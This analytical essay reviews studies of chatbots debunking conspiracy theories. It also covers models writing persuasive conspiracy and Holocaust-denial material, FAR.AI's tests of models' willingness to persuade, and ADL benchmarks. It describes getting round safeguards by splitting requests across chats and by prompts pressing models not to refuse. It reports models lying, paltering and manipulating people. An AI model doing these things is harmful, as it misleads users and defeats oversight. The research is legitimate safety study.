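The judging models also made mistakes. OpenAI had a rule that its models should help prevent immediate harm while giving only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked several replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which the person in danger needed. A judge that read a rule about denialist text just as literally could penalise a good rebuttal for quoting the disinfection claim, or pass a leaflet that misleads readers with true statements. The rule should therefore depend on what an ordinary reader would come away believing, and its examples should include a rebuttal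 that quotes denial at length.

### Cases that defeat both methods

Someone can gather denialist arguments one question at a time. A propagandist might ask about a dozen claims of fraud in the 2020 election, each in a separate chat. The questions look sincere, and each answer includes what the recounts and audits found, so it would be acceptable if printed alone. He could then copy only the sentence stating the claim from each answer and have a list of accusations without the replies.

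If a propagandist asked all his questions in one conversation, the model might detect that he never responded to the evidence and asked for each claim in fewer words than the last. But a journalist preparing a fact-check could do much the same. Across separate chats, only the company could see the pattern, and looking for it would mean monitoring everyone who asks about sensitive subjects. Since the propagandist still has to turn his list of claims into persuasive text, it seems reasonable to answer questions even though some answers will be copied.

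Requests for fiction are harder to judge because a novel may need the persuasive text. If a character's uncle explains his theory about the 2020 election convincingly at dinner, his speech may also convince a stranger who finds it online without the family's replies. The model can't verify that the novel exists, and even if it does, anyone could still copy the speech.

The model can still consider what the story needs. A denialist uncle at dinner gets dates wrong, trails off and takes offence, and his niece's reaction can show readers that he is persuasive. He rarely needs footnotes or a closing appeal to share his message. A request for his complete ten-page pamphlet as an appendix is a request for a pamphlet, whatever the rest of the book is like. Some novels include such documents, and their authors will have to write those pages themselves or accept extracts.

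Moderators training filters need denialist posts without rebuttals, because rebuttals would train the filter to detect the wrong thing. These posts therefore fail the text-based test. Training a filter is a good purpose, but any user can claim to be doing it.

A company that gives moderators separate access to its model can check who employs them and record what the model produces. This also means judging intent, but people do it, using evidence a model doesn't have. Moderators can also start with posts their platforms have already removed, and have a model write new ones only where those are scarce, for instance in Romanian.

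## Does evidence from a chatbot change believers' minds?

A detailed answer about the gas chambers is easier to justify if evidence sometimes leads people who half believe a denial claim to give it up. Many psychologists have doubted that it does. They argue that people adopt conspiracy theories to meet a need, such as certainty or control over their lives, and that contrary evidence doesn't remove that need.

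Most denial claims imply a conspiracy theory. The claim that the SS only disinfected clothes at Auschwitz, for example, requires that a great many survivors, guards and clerks told the same lie or forged documents to support it. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from experiments with debunking dialogues, in which a model presents evidence against a claim that the user believes or half believes.

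### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024, reports the best-known of these experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. A committed believer often knows details that a sceptic has never heard of, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different details. A language model can respond to the specific evidence each person brings up.

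In the first experiment, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out people who described no conspiracy theory or rated theirs below 50. They randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model and the rest to discuss a neutral topic with it.

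Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the first group, the model received each person's reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the theory. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again.

The control group's neutral conversations matter because everyone in the analysis had first rated their belief in the upper half of the scale. Some people who give a high rating once will give a lower one the next time for no particular reason, and without a control group the researchers could have mistaken this for persuasion. Belief fell by about 1% in the control group and 21% among people who had discussed their theory. After adjusting for first ratings, the difference between the groups was 16.8 points. In a second experiment, which introduced the subject differently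 and prevented participants from pasting in text, the difference was 12.3 points.

People can lose a fifth of their belief in a theory without rejecting it. Someone who started at 80 and had the average reduction would end at about 63, still more inclined to believe than not. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton compared a conspiracy theory to junk food ("You eat it, but you're still hungry") and argued that the longings behind such beliefs remain.

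The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings at the end of the conversation. If those longings were decisive, one might have expected the belief to return. Even when the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, they found an effect of 12.7 points.

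The conversations had less effect on people who considered the theory extremely important to how they understood the world. Their belief fell by about six points more than the control group's. Belief fell more among people with greater trust in institutions and in generative AI. This is discouraging for correcting false beliefs about vaccines, which often involve distrust of institutions. Participants' belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories also fell by about three points, although each conversation had covered only one theory.

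The model's claims need to be accurate as well as persuasive. A professional fact-checker hired by the researchers examined 128 of them and rated one misleading and none false.

### The errors in the data

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the study, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while a journal investigates. The researchers had learned that some published values were hard to reproduce from the public data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults they reported to the journal. The researchers had not applied the criteria for including participants as the article described, and an error in the code that merged the data had left extra, spliced rows in the public dataset.

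Screening errors can create a false effect in an experiment like this if they remove more of the stubborn believers from one group than from the other. Here the researchers went back to the raw data and reported that the corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand released their corrected data on 29 September 2026. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* includes 748 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original article reported 2,190 believers. The revised abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The more precise effects, such as the 16.8 points, come from the 2024 article and are best treated as approximate.

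New experiments protect against such errors better than a re-analysis does, because they don't depend on the old data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said, without giving figures, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Nyhan also thought that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before publication, which might have caught the problem two years earlier.

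### Which part of the conversation works

A model in these conversations is polite, writes fluently, pays attention to the person's reasons and supplies facts. The same team tried to separate these factors in *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 participants and eight versions of the conversation. In one version, the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds. In others, they asked participants to debate the AI, had it keep its explanations short, or had it give information without otherwise trying to persuade.

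The conversations reduced belief in nearly all of these versions. They had no effect in the one where the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-based approach. These self-reports are weaker support for the role of evidence than the randomized comparison with the version that lacked it, because people don't always know what influenced them.

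Rand told Nieman Lab that the team had also instructed the model to present the facts without building rapport, and that this worked just as well. He guessed that an outright rude model would do worse.

These results are a reason for a model to include some evidence even when it declines to write a denialist leaflet. A reply that calls Holocaust denial false and hurtful without giving evidence resembles the one version of the conversation that failed. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in that version was still trying hard to persuade, while a model that refuses usually ends the conversation.

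The chatbot's perceived identity seems to matter less than its evidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 participants discussed either a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a model. The researchers randomly described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and varied whether it used a human-like tone. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell in every group, with no significant differences between groups. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

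A well-informed person could presumably do the same if the believer would listen. But few people could, without preparation, recall what the SS construction office wrote in March 1943 and then answer a follow-up question about Fred Leuchter's samples. A model's main advantage is that it can do this for almost any theory at any hour.

### Theories that are only a few days old

A model can draw on large literatures about Auschwitz and the moon landings, but there may be hardly any evidence against a conspiracy theory about something that happened last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run 6 to 8 days after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered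 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with conspiratorial beliefs about Kirk's murder.

Half the participants discussed their belief with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 facts about the event, with citations. The others debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| | After the attempt on Trump | After Kirk's murder |
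|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief compared with the cats-or-dogs conversation | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Fall in belief compared with the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

The first two rows show that the list of facts reduced belief by only about one point more than an argument about pets did. This supports the idea that general corrections miss whatever a particular believer finds convincing. Still, seven points is less than half the effect in the first 2024 experiment, so the model was probably at some disadvantage without a body of evidence to use.

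The model partly made up for this by changing its approach. After the attempt on Trump's life, when the gunman's motives were unknown, it relied less on facts than it had with older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked people what evidence would support their suspicions, and directed them to credible sources. More information was available after Kirk's murder, and the model argued much as it did about older theories.

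A model could use the same approach when someone asks about fraud in last week's election. It can point out that an unexplained delay isn't evidence of a plot without claiming to know that the count was right. But some early suspicions turn out to be true. Costello and colleagues say that debunking ought to fail in such cases, at least where evidence of the real conspiracy exists. Early on, that evidence may not exist, and a model instructed to argue people out of every suspicion could then talk them out of a correct one. A model that says the matter is still open avoids most of that risk.

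In 34 cases in the experiment after Kirk's death, the model wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training had ended before he was killed. In effect, it denied a well-documented killing when it was supposed to be correcting a conspiracy theory about it. Leaving these cases out didn't change the immediate results much, but a model that people consult about recent events needs a way to look them up.

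*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* also tested whether the conversations protected people against later theories. When police found a second gunman near Trump two months after the first assassination attempt, 270 of the original believers answered a new survey. Those who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. An earlier version of the paper described them as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about it, which overstates the result. If half of a group holds a belief, halving the odds lowers the share to a third, not a quarter.

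In a follow-up to the Kirk experiment about a month later, 872 believers answered questions about a deadly attack on a church in Michigan. Those who had discussed Kirk's murder with the model were no less inclined than the others to see a conspiracy in the attack. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had chosen to return. So there is fairly good evidence that a conversation weakens the belief it deals with, but much less that it makes people more skeptical of conspiracy theories in general.

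### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports the debunking experiment closest to Holocaust denial. Researchers randomly assigned 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either to discuss it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it, or to one of two control groups.

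The conversations substantially reduced belief in the theories. They also made participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews more favourable towards them. At least some participants seem to have disliked Jews partly because of what they believed Jews had done, and to have softened when they learned it was false. For them, the theories seem to have been more than excuses for a dislike they already had.

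The Anti-Defamation League, which would welcome a cheap way to reduce antisemitism, supported the study. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which limits how much anyone could have adjusted the analysis to get a favorable result.

This result doesn't contradict Pierre Vidal-Naquet's rule against holding discussions with deniers, since he meant people like Robert Faurisson, who had a public reputation to defend. A participant in an online survey can change a rating from 80 to 60 without anyone finding out. Privacy may be one of a chatbot's more useful features for someone who has argued for a denial claim in front of friends and now doubts it.

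### Vaccines and the 2020 election

Some participants in the 2024 experiments chose theories about COVID-19 or the 2020 presidential election. Belief fell 11.8 points more than in the control group for the COVID-19 theories and 10.6 points more for the election theories. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect for the election theories could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 16 points. Both also come from the analysis before it was corrected. Even so, any drop in belief that Trump won in 2020 is notable, because that claim is strongly tied to party loyalty.

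Trials that deal only with vaccines have had more mixed results. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*, Sehgal and colleagues (2025) recruited 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. One group received no message and another read official public health material. The other two groups talked with a chatbot for three minutes. It gave one group short conversational replies and the other longer replies with bullet points.

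Parents who used one of two chatbots became 7 to 10 points more willing to have their children vaccinated than parents who received no message. But the conversational chatbot did worse than the official material, and the other did no better. After 15 days the chatbots' effect had faded, while the official material's had lasted.

This seems to contradict the Trump and Kirk experiments, in which a list of facts had almost no effect. The results may differ because the experiments involved different kinds of people. A hesitant parent often has no theory to refute and mainly wants to know what the vaccine does and how safe it is, which a good leaflet explains. Someone who thinks the government staged a shooting has particular reasons that a general list won't cover. If so, a model should ask what has made the person doubtful to find out which kind of person it is talking to. It could then give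 the hesitant parent a plain summary from a health service, or go through the conspiracy believer's evidence piece by piece.

The parents in that trial reported only what they intended to do. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake among middle school girls* (Hou et al., 2025) measured vaccinations and appointments. In a trial of more than 2,600 families in China, some parents had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. About 7% of their daughters received the vaccine or had an appointment for it, compared with about 2% of the other daughters. These percentages are small, but a booked appointment is harder to fake than a stated intention. Many of these parents probably had practical questions rather than anti-vaccine beliefs, so the trial can't show that a chatbot would persuade someone convinced that vaccines cause autism.

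### The dispute over correcting science misinformation

The chatbot results look surprising beside some research on ordinary corrections. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results from 74 reports, with about 61,000 participants. They concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation did not, on average, succeed.

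Their average effect was 0.19 standard deviations in the direction of the correction, which would be small but useful. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.43, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight backfire to a moderate benefit. This result doesn't establish whether corrections work, but headlines about such findings often treat them as evidence that corrections fail.

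Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, called the conclusion "dire" and criticised the analysis for averaging very different experiments, since the result may describe none of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detailed corrections have an effect of 0.5 and one-line warnings an effect of −0.1. If there are equally many of each, the average is 0.2, which would be almost no help to someone deciding how to correct a rumour. Butler and colleagues have also disputed the conclusion, and the argument has continued in a published reply.

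In Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis, the differences in how well corrections worked are more useful to a model answering questions than the average effect. Corrections worked better when they were detailed and when people were likely to know both sides of the issue already. They worked less well on health topics and on politically polarized topics, and vaccines now belong to both categories.

Chatbots can supply plenty of the detail that helped in those studies. Dollman (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data in *Debunkbot Analysis* and called the study an important advance in method because earlier research on corrections had relied mostly on fixed texts. Whoever writes a fixed text has to guess what its readers believe. The typical correction may do little, while a long reply to someone's own reasons does considerably more, so both findings could be right.

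### How far the results carry over to ordinary use

Participants in the experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings came from an online research platform. They had agreed to take part and had a reason to stay in the conversation that a believer at home lacks. Even so, in the first of those experiments, 32 people quit after being assigned to discuss their theory, compared with three assigned to discuss pets and none assigned to read the list. The researchers cautiously counted those who quit as unmoved, but outside an experiment many more people would leave or never start.

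This limit matters most for anyone who hopes to use chatbots to reach believers. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the researchers see getting people to engage as the main challenge. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello suggests using the chatbot as an "external mediator" in a disagreement, which might suit the daughter whose father blames vaccines for a grandchild's autism, if he agreed to try it. But someone who asks a model why the disinfection claim is wrong is already engaging. The experiments may even understate how much an answer can help people who ask sincerely, since they want to know and the participants were mostly just willing to talk.

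The models in the main experiments were also instructed to persuade, whereas OpenAI's rules tell a model not to persuade unless the user asks. This difference may not matter much, because in *Just the facts*, information alone still reduced belief. Models can also be instructed to argue for conspiracy theories, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise belief in such theories as well as lower it.

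Nearly all the evidence comes from participants rating their own belief on a slider. They may guess what result the researchers want and give it to them, although Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which this had little influence on anonymous online experiments. Participants would also be unlikely to still be doing this two months later. A more serious worry is that a lower rating may not come with any other change. Someone who goes from 80 to 63 on the claim that vaccines cause autism may still refuse the next vaccine, or may stop telling other parents to refuse it, and these outcomes matter far more than the rating.

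The research also depends heavily on one team. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists the 2024 study and most of its follow-ups as their team's work. This makes Nyhan's experiments and the vaccine trials valuable. The less favorable results in the vaccine trials came from researchers who compared the chatbot with a stronger alternative than saying nothing.

A study comparing answers with refusals would be even more useful for deciding how models should handle denial. Researchers could recruit people who half believe the disinfection claim and have a model give some a detailed answer, some a short refusal with the main facts, and some only a refusal. A month later, they could check what each group believed and where those who got only a refusal had looked for an answer.

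## How persuasive is denial written by a model, and how readily do models write it?

A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may be just as good at talking people into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-4o, published in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The team included all three researchers who wrote the 2024 debunking study.

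### Arguing for a theory and against it

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they half believed it. A separate model checked that the description sounded uncertain. Participants then rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned these participants to talk with a version of GPT-4o that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating their belief again.

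Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because someone at 50 can move equally far in either direction. People who already firmly believe or reject a claim have little room to become more certain.

Study 1 used a variant of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Study 2 used the standard model that OpenAI supplies to developers. In Study 3, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments.

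| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | 13.7 points | 11.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | 12.1 points | 12.9 points | 11.2 points |

In Studies 1 and 2, the rises and falls were too similar to distinguish statistically. The standard model promoted the theories as readily as the variant in Study 1, so OpenAI's safeguards had no measurable effect here. The instructions in both studies allowed the model to lie and invent evidence.

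None of the experiments had a group that discussed a neutral topic, so these figures are changes from participants' own first ratings. But the researchers assigned people at random, so the gap of about 26 points between the two groups in Study 1 is good evidence that the model's arguments changed their ratings.

Debunking and promotion differed in ways the averages don't show. In Study 1, debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion did so for only 8%. Promotion more often produced a small rise in belief. It seems to have persuaded many people that the theory might be true, whereas debunking led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. This is somewhat reassuring, but a small rise can be enough for a denialist, who often needs only to make a settled fact look open to doubt.

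The effects also varied by subject. Among the 101 people in Study 1 who chose a theory about COVID-19, promotion raised belief by 20.5 points and debunking lowered it by 17.5. Some of these theories were about where the virus came from, so the result is only indirect evidence about vaccine claims. Among the 56 who chose a theory about manipulation of US elections, promotion raised belief by 13.6 points. Debunking lowered it by 5.6, an estimate so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Fifty-six people are too few to establish that election theories are easier to spread than to correct.

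Participants liked the promoting version better. In Study 1 they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking version. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion. They judged the two versions about equally unbiased.

Costello and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so debunking challenged their judgement and promotion confirmed it. Training a model on users' ratings could therefore reward it more for promoting such theories than for correcting them.

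### Correcting the beliefs afterwards

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people with beliefs a model had planted, so they told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI might have misled them. Participants then talked to another copy of the model, which was given the earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 in Study 2, to below its level before the first conversation.

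So people can abandon a belief they got from a model, at least within the hour. But these people received a nearly ideal correction, which readers of the Auschwitz leaflet do not get. It came minutes after the falsehoods, addressed each one and began by telling people that the AI might have deceived them.

Because of the correction, the researchers also couldn't measure how long the new beliefs would have lasted. The reductions in belief in the 2024 debunking study persisted for two months. Increases in belief caused by a model might last as long, or they might fade once people hear the other side.

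### Telling the model to be accurate

In Study 3, the researchers again asked GPT-4o to persuade people, but told it not to lie or invent evidence. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion raised belief by 4.8 points, less than half the rise in Study 2.

One reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, compared with a failure rate of under 1% for debunking. The researchers read 60 of these failures and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate facts. These conversations worked as debunking and lowered belief by 14.4 points.

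Those failures pull down the average for Study 3. If belief fell by 14.4 points in 14.6% of conversations and rose by 4.8 points overall, it must have risen by about eight points in the rest:

(0.854 × 8.1) − (0.146 × 14.4) ≈ 4.8

A rise of eight points is about two-thirds of the rise in Study 2. Costello and colleagues write that the instruction reduced the effect by 67% in these conversations, but their other figures fit an effect 67% as large, so the wording seems to be a slip. Accuracy therefore seems to have weakened the model's case for conspiracies by about a third when it did argue for them.

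The remaining persuasion appears to have come largely from paltering. The researchers used a model with web search to fact-check 95,705 claims from the three studies and score each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. In Study 2, claims supporting conspiracies averaged 77 and claims against them averaged 89. In Study 3, the averages were almost equal, at 90 and 91, but the model promoting the theories could still stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them innocent.

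Lying may not have been essential to persuade people, even when the model was allowed to lie. In the quarter of Study 1's promotional conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points, almost exactly the study's average. The comparable rise in Study 2 was 9.7 points.

Paltering is the researchers' interpretation, since they scored each claim separately and didn't measure the impression the claims left together. Some of the theories people chose may also have been partly true, in which case accurate evidence should have raised belief. Still, the result supports the worry that a delousing leaflet could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true.

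An instruction to be accurate is easy to add, and an operator who wants an honest chatbot has good reason to add it, but a propagandist would leave it out. Costello and colleagues present it as proof that a developer can steer a model towards the truth, and they don't claim it would stop someone determined to misuse the model. To protect people from an operator who wants to mislead them, a developer would have to train the model to be accurate even when no one instructs it to be.

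### From a conversation to a leaflet

The experiments tested conversations, so they apply more directly to a chatbot that an operator has told to promote denial than to a leaflet. GPT-4o could respond to what each participant found convincing, whereas a leaflet gives every reader the same text. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life and the murder of Charlie Kirk, a fixed list of facts reduced belief in conspiracies far less than a conversation did. If promoting denial works the same way, a denialist leaflet would persuade fewer of its readers than GPT-4o persuaded in these studies. Separate versions for new mothers and soldiers would be more persuasive than a single leaflet but less persuasive than a conversation.

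The researchers also didn't compare GPT-4o's arguments with the videos and articles that already promote the same theories. Their results show that a model can write effective propaganda, but not whether it writes better propaganda than people do. The argument that denial is already online depends on that comparison.

The results are also limited because all the participants were undecided about a topic they had chosen themselves. In Study 1, 178 people chose the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Many Americans are unsure about that, but far fewer are unsure whether the SS used gas chambers. The results are therefore more relevant to a teenager who has just watched a convincing denialist video about delousing than to an average reader, who would probably dismiss the leaflet.

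GPT-4o is also an old model. OpenAI released it in 2024, and ChatGPT had reached version 5.2 by the month the study appeared. A newer model might argue better, refuse more often, or both.

GPT-4o promoted the theories because the experimenters told it to, so the study isn't evidence that a model will steer ordinary users towards fraud theories when they ask about the 2020 election. The harm from this ability depends on who gives the instructions and whether models follow them.

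### FAR.AI's test of attempts to persuade

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation with several staff on the January study, has measured how often models follow such instructions. For *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues wrote 600 statements in six groups of 100, ranging from harmless opinions to incitement to mass murder. One group was conspiracy theories. For each statement, they told a model to persuade someone to accept it. GPT-4o played that person, whose initial belief in the statement was 20 or less out of 100.

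GPT-4o also classified whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's in 84% of cases. Because no real person read the arguments, the test could include subjects on which experimenters couldn't ethically persuade anyone, but it can't show whether the arguments would have worked.

Kowal and colleagues tested twelve models in 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. Most tried to persuade on nearly every conspiracy theory. Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3, o4-mini and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B were the exceptions, refusing some.

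Models were often more willing to promote a harmful act than to help with it. GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 most harmful statements. When the researchers rewrote these as requests for help carrying out the acts, it refused every one. Training a model not to assist with violence evidently doesn't teach it to avoid recommending violence. Models could write denial even more readily, because a leaflet about vaccines or stolen ballots may not propose any act they have learned to refuse to help with.

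FAR.AI reported its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts to persuade on harmful topics.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in a newer round in February 2026, reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never tried to persuade people of the most harmful statements. They refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about AI escaping human control. That was an improvement on earlier models, which had hardly ever refused, but the two models still argued for most of the conspiracy theories.

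Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even on the most harmful topics, where the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion 35% of the time. Its compliance also depended on how much it reasoned before replying. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the most harmful statements at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high setting. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

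Google's safety report had also found Gemini 3 Pro more likely than earlier models to try to manipulate people. Google saw no evidence that the model was better at manipulation, but Kowal and colleagues point out that Google had too little data to tell.

The test's instructions pushed the models hard and described the exercise as research, which might make a cautious model more willing. When Kowal and colleagues removed that framing, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the most harmful statements, so the framing probably explains some of the compliance but not most of it.

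A more basic objection is that arguing for a conspiracy theory on request may be a legitimate service. Claude Opus 4.5's behavior in FAR.AI's test looks much like the policy in its published system prompt, which rules out only very extreme positions, although that prompt applies only in Anthropic's own apps. But a user who requests a one-sided essay knows it is one-sided, whereas the simulated person in the test couldn't see the instruction to persuade, which was in the test's system prompt. That person was in the same position as the leaflet's reader, so even people who want models to write freely have some reason to be troubled by the results.

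The February figures also suggest that the models' remaining willingness partly reflects their developers' priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic brought attempts on the most harmful topics close to zero, so they could presumably reduce attempts on conspiracies further. It is harder to say whether they should, because a rule covering all conspiracy theories would also block some that deserve a hearing.

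### Open-weight models

Two of the twelve models FAR.AI tested were open-weight. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all of the most harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b often answered them without trying to persuade, for instance by discussing how the police study a crime.

In a student project from January 2026, Begmuratov ran part of FAR.AI's test on four open-weight models with 100 conspiracy statements, and the models tried to persuade on 85% to 100% of them. He also found that safety training worked less well in small models when the conversation was in Uzbek. The project lasted only five weeks, but its results agree with FAR.AI's.

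In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published *The Safety Divide*, which tested models on requests more closely related to Holocaust denial. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) reports that the test covered 17 models, including Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama. Jewish Insider (2025) reports that models produced Holocaust denial in about 14% of cases. The ADL scored each model out of 100 based on how often it refused, evaded the request or supplied harmful content. Among the open models, Phi-4 scored highest with 84 and Gemma-3 lowest with 57.

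For comparison, the ADL scored GPT-4o at 94 and GPT-5 at 75. Phi-4 did better than GPT-5, so a downloadable model isn't always easier to misuse than one hosted by a company. GPT-4o scored high even though it was among the models most willing to promote conspiracies in FAR.AI's test. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained it to recognise antisemitism but not conspiracy theories in general, which would fit FitzGerald and colleagues' suspicion that companies add safeguards one topic at a time.

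Jewish News' *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* stresses that the ADL used a very elaborate prompt that pressed the models not to refuse. Someone who simply asked for the same material might have received less. The 14% is a reasonable guide to what a persistent user could get in late 2025, though a determined user could keep trying, and no company watches for repeated attempts on a downloaded model.

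### What the ADL AI Index rewards

The ADL's larger study concerns more ordinary conversations. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), released on 28 January, announced an index based on more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025. Researchers put survey questions and open-ended prompts to six models, held longer conversations with them, and asked them to summarise documents and interpret images. Gizmodo gives the versions of five of the models, and JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* the scores out of 100:

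| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49 |
| Llama 4 | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

A model scored well if it recognised a false or hateful theory and educated the user about it. In one task, researchers supplied an article denying the Holocaust and asked the model for a summary and talking points to support it. Daniel Kelley of the ADL told JNS that models scored higher if they refused and explained why, and lower if they complied.

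The Index's scores therefore depend on a view of how models should behave. Someone who thinks a model should write whatever adults request would consider some of the low-scoring responses correct. People who want models to answer questions but decline to write propaganda would agree with the ADL about the talking points, but they might be less sure about the summary, since students and historians have good reasons to ask what a denialist article contains.

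The failures the ADL lists include summaries that set out arguments for a hateful theory with no counterarguments and no indication that the theory is harmful. The ADL doesn't seem to object to summaries themselves, so one that explained the theory's errors would presumably have scored better. That standard suits most users, though a historian who wanted only an abstract of an article by Robert Faurisson might find the rebuttal unnecessary.

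Models did worst on document summaries and best on survey questions. According to Gizmodo, even Grok largely passed the survey questions. Models often identify a theory as false when asked directly but don't mention that it is false during another task. GPT-4o did something similar with the loaded questions about German parties. If a user pastes in a denialist article, a model's knowledge of history is of little use unless the summary includes it.

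The main dispute about the Index is over what it counts as antisemitism. In *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*, ADL researcher Morgan Clark told Adler that the ADL's definition covers both anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist material. Her team sometimes replaced "Jews" with "Zionists" in false statements, such as the claim that Jews caused the September 11 attacks. That claim is false in either form, but other statements about Zionism are matters of political opinion.

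Critics have long objected to the ADL's approach. The Center for Security, Race and Rights at Rutgers Law School (Rutgers CSRR, 2025) argues that since 1974 the ADL has promoted an idea of "new antisemitism" that conflates criticism of Israel with hatred of Jews. Evolve's *Weaponizing Definitions* similarly argues that the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition treats many forms of legitimate criticism of Israel as antisemitic. These objections apply to any overall score that includes the disputed category, though neither source was discussing the Index.

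Criticisms of the ADL's definition matter much less for Holocaust denial, which the ADL counts as anti-Jewish and almost none of those critics would defend. The models generally refuted denial better than they refuted anti-Zionist or extremist material. Their overall scores may therefore make them look worse at handling denial than they are, and ranking them on denial alone could change their order.

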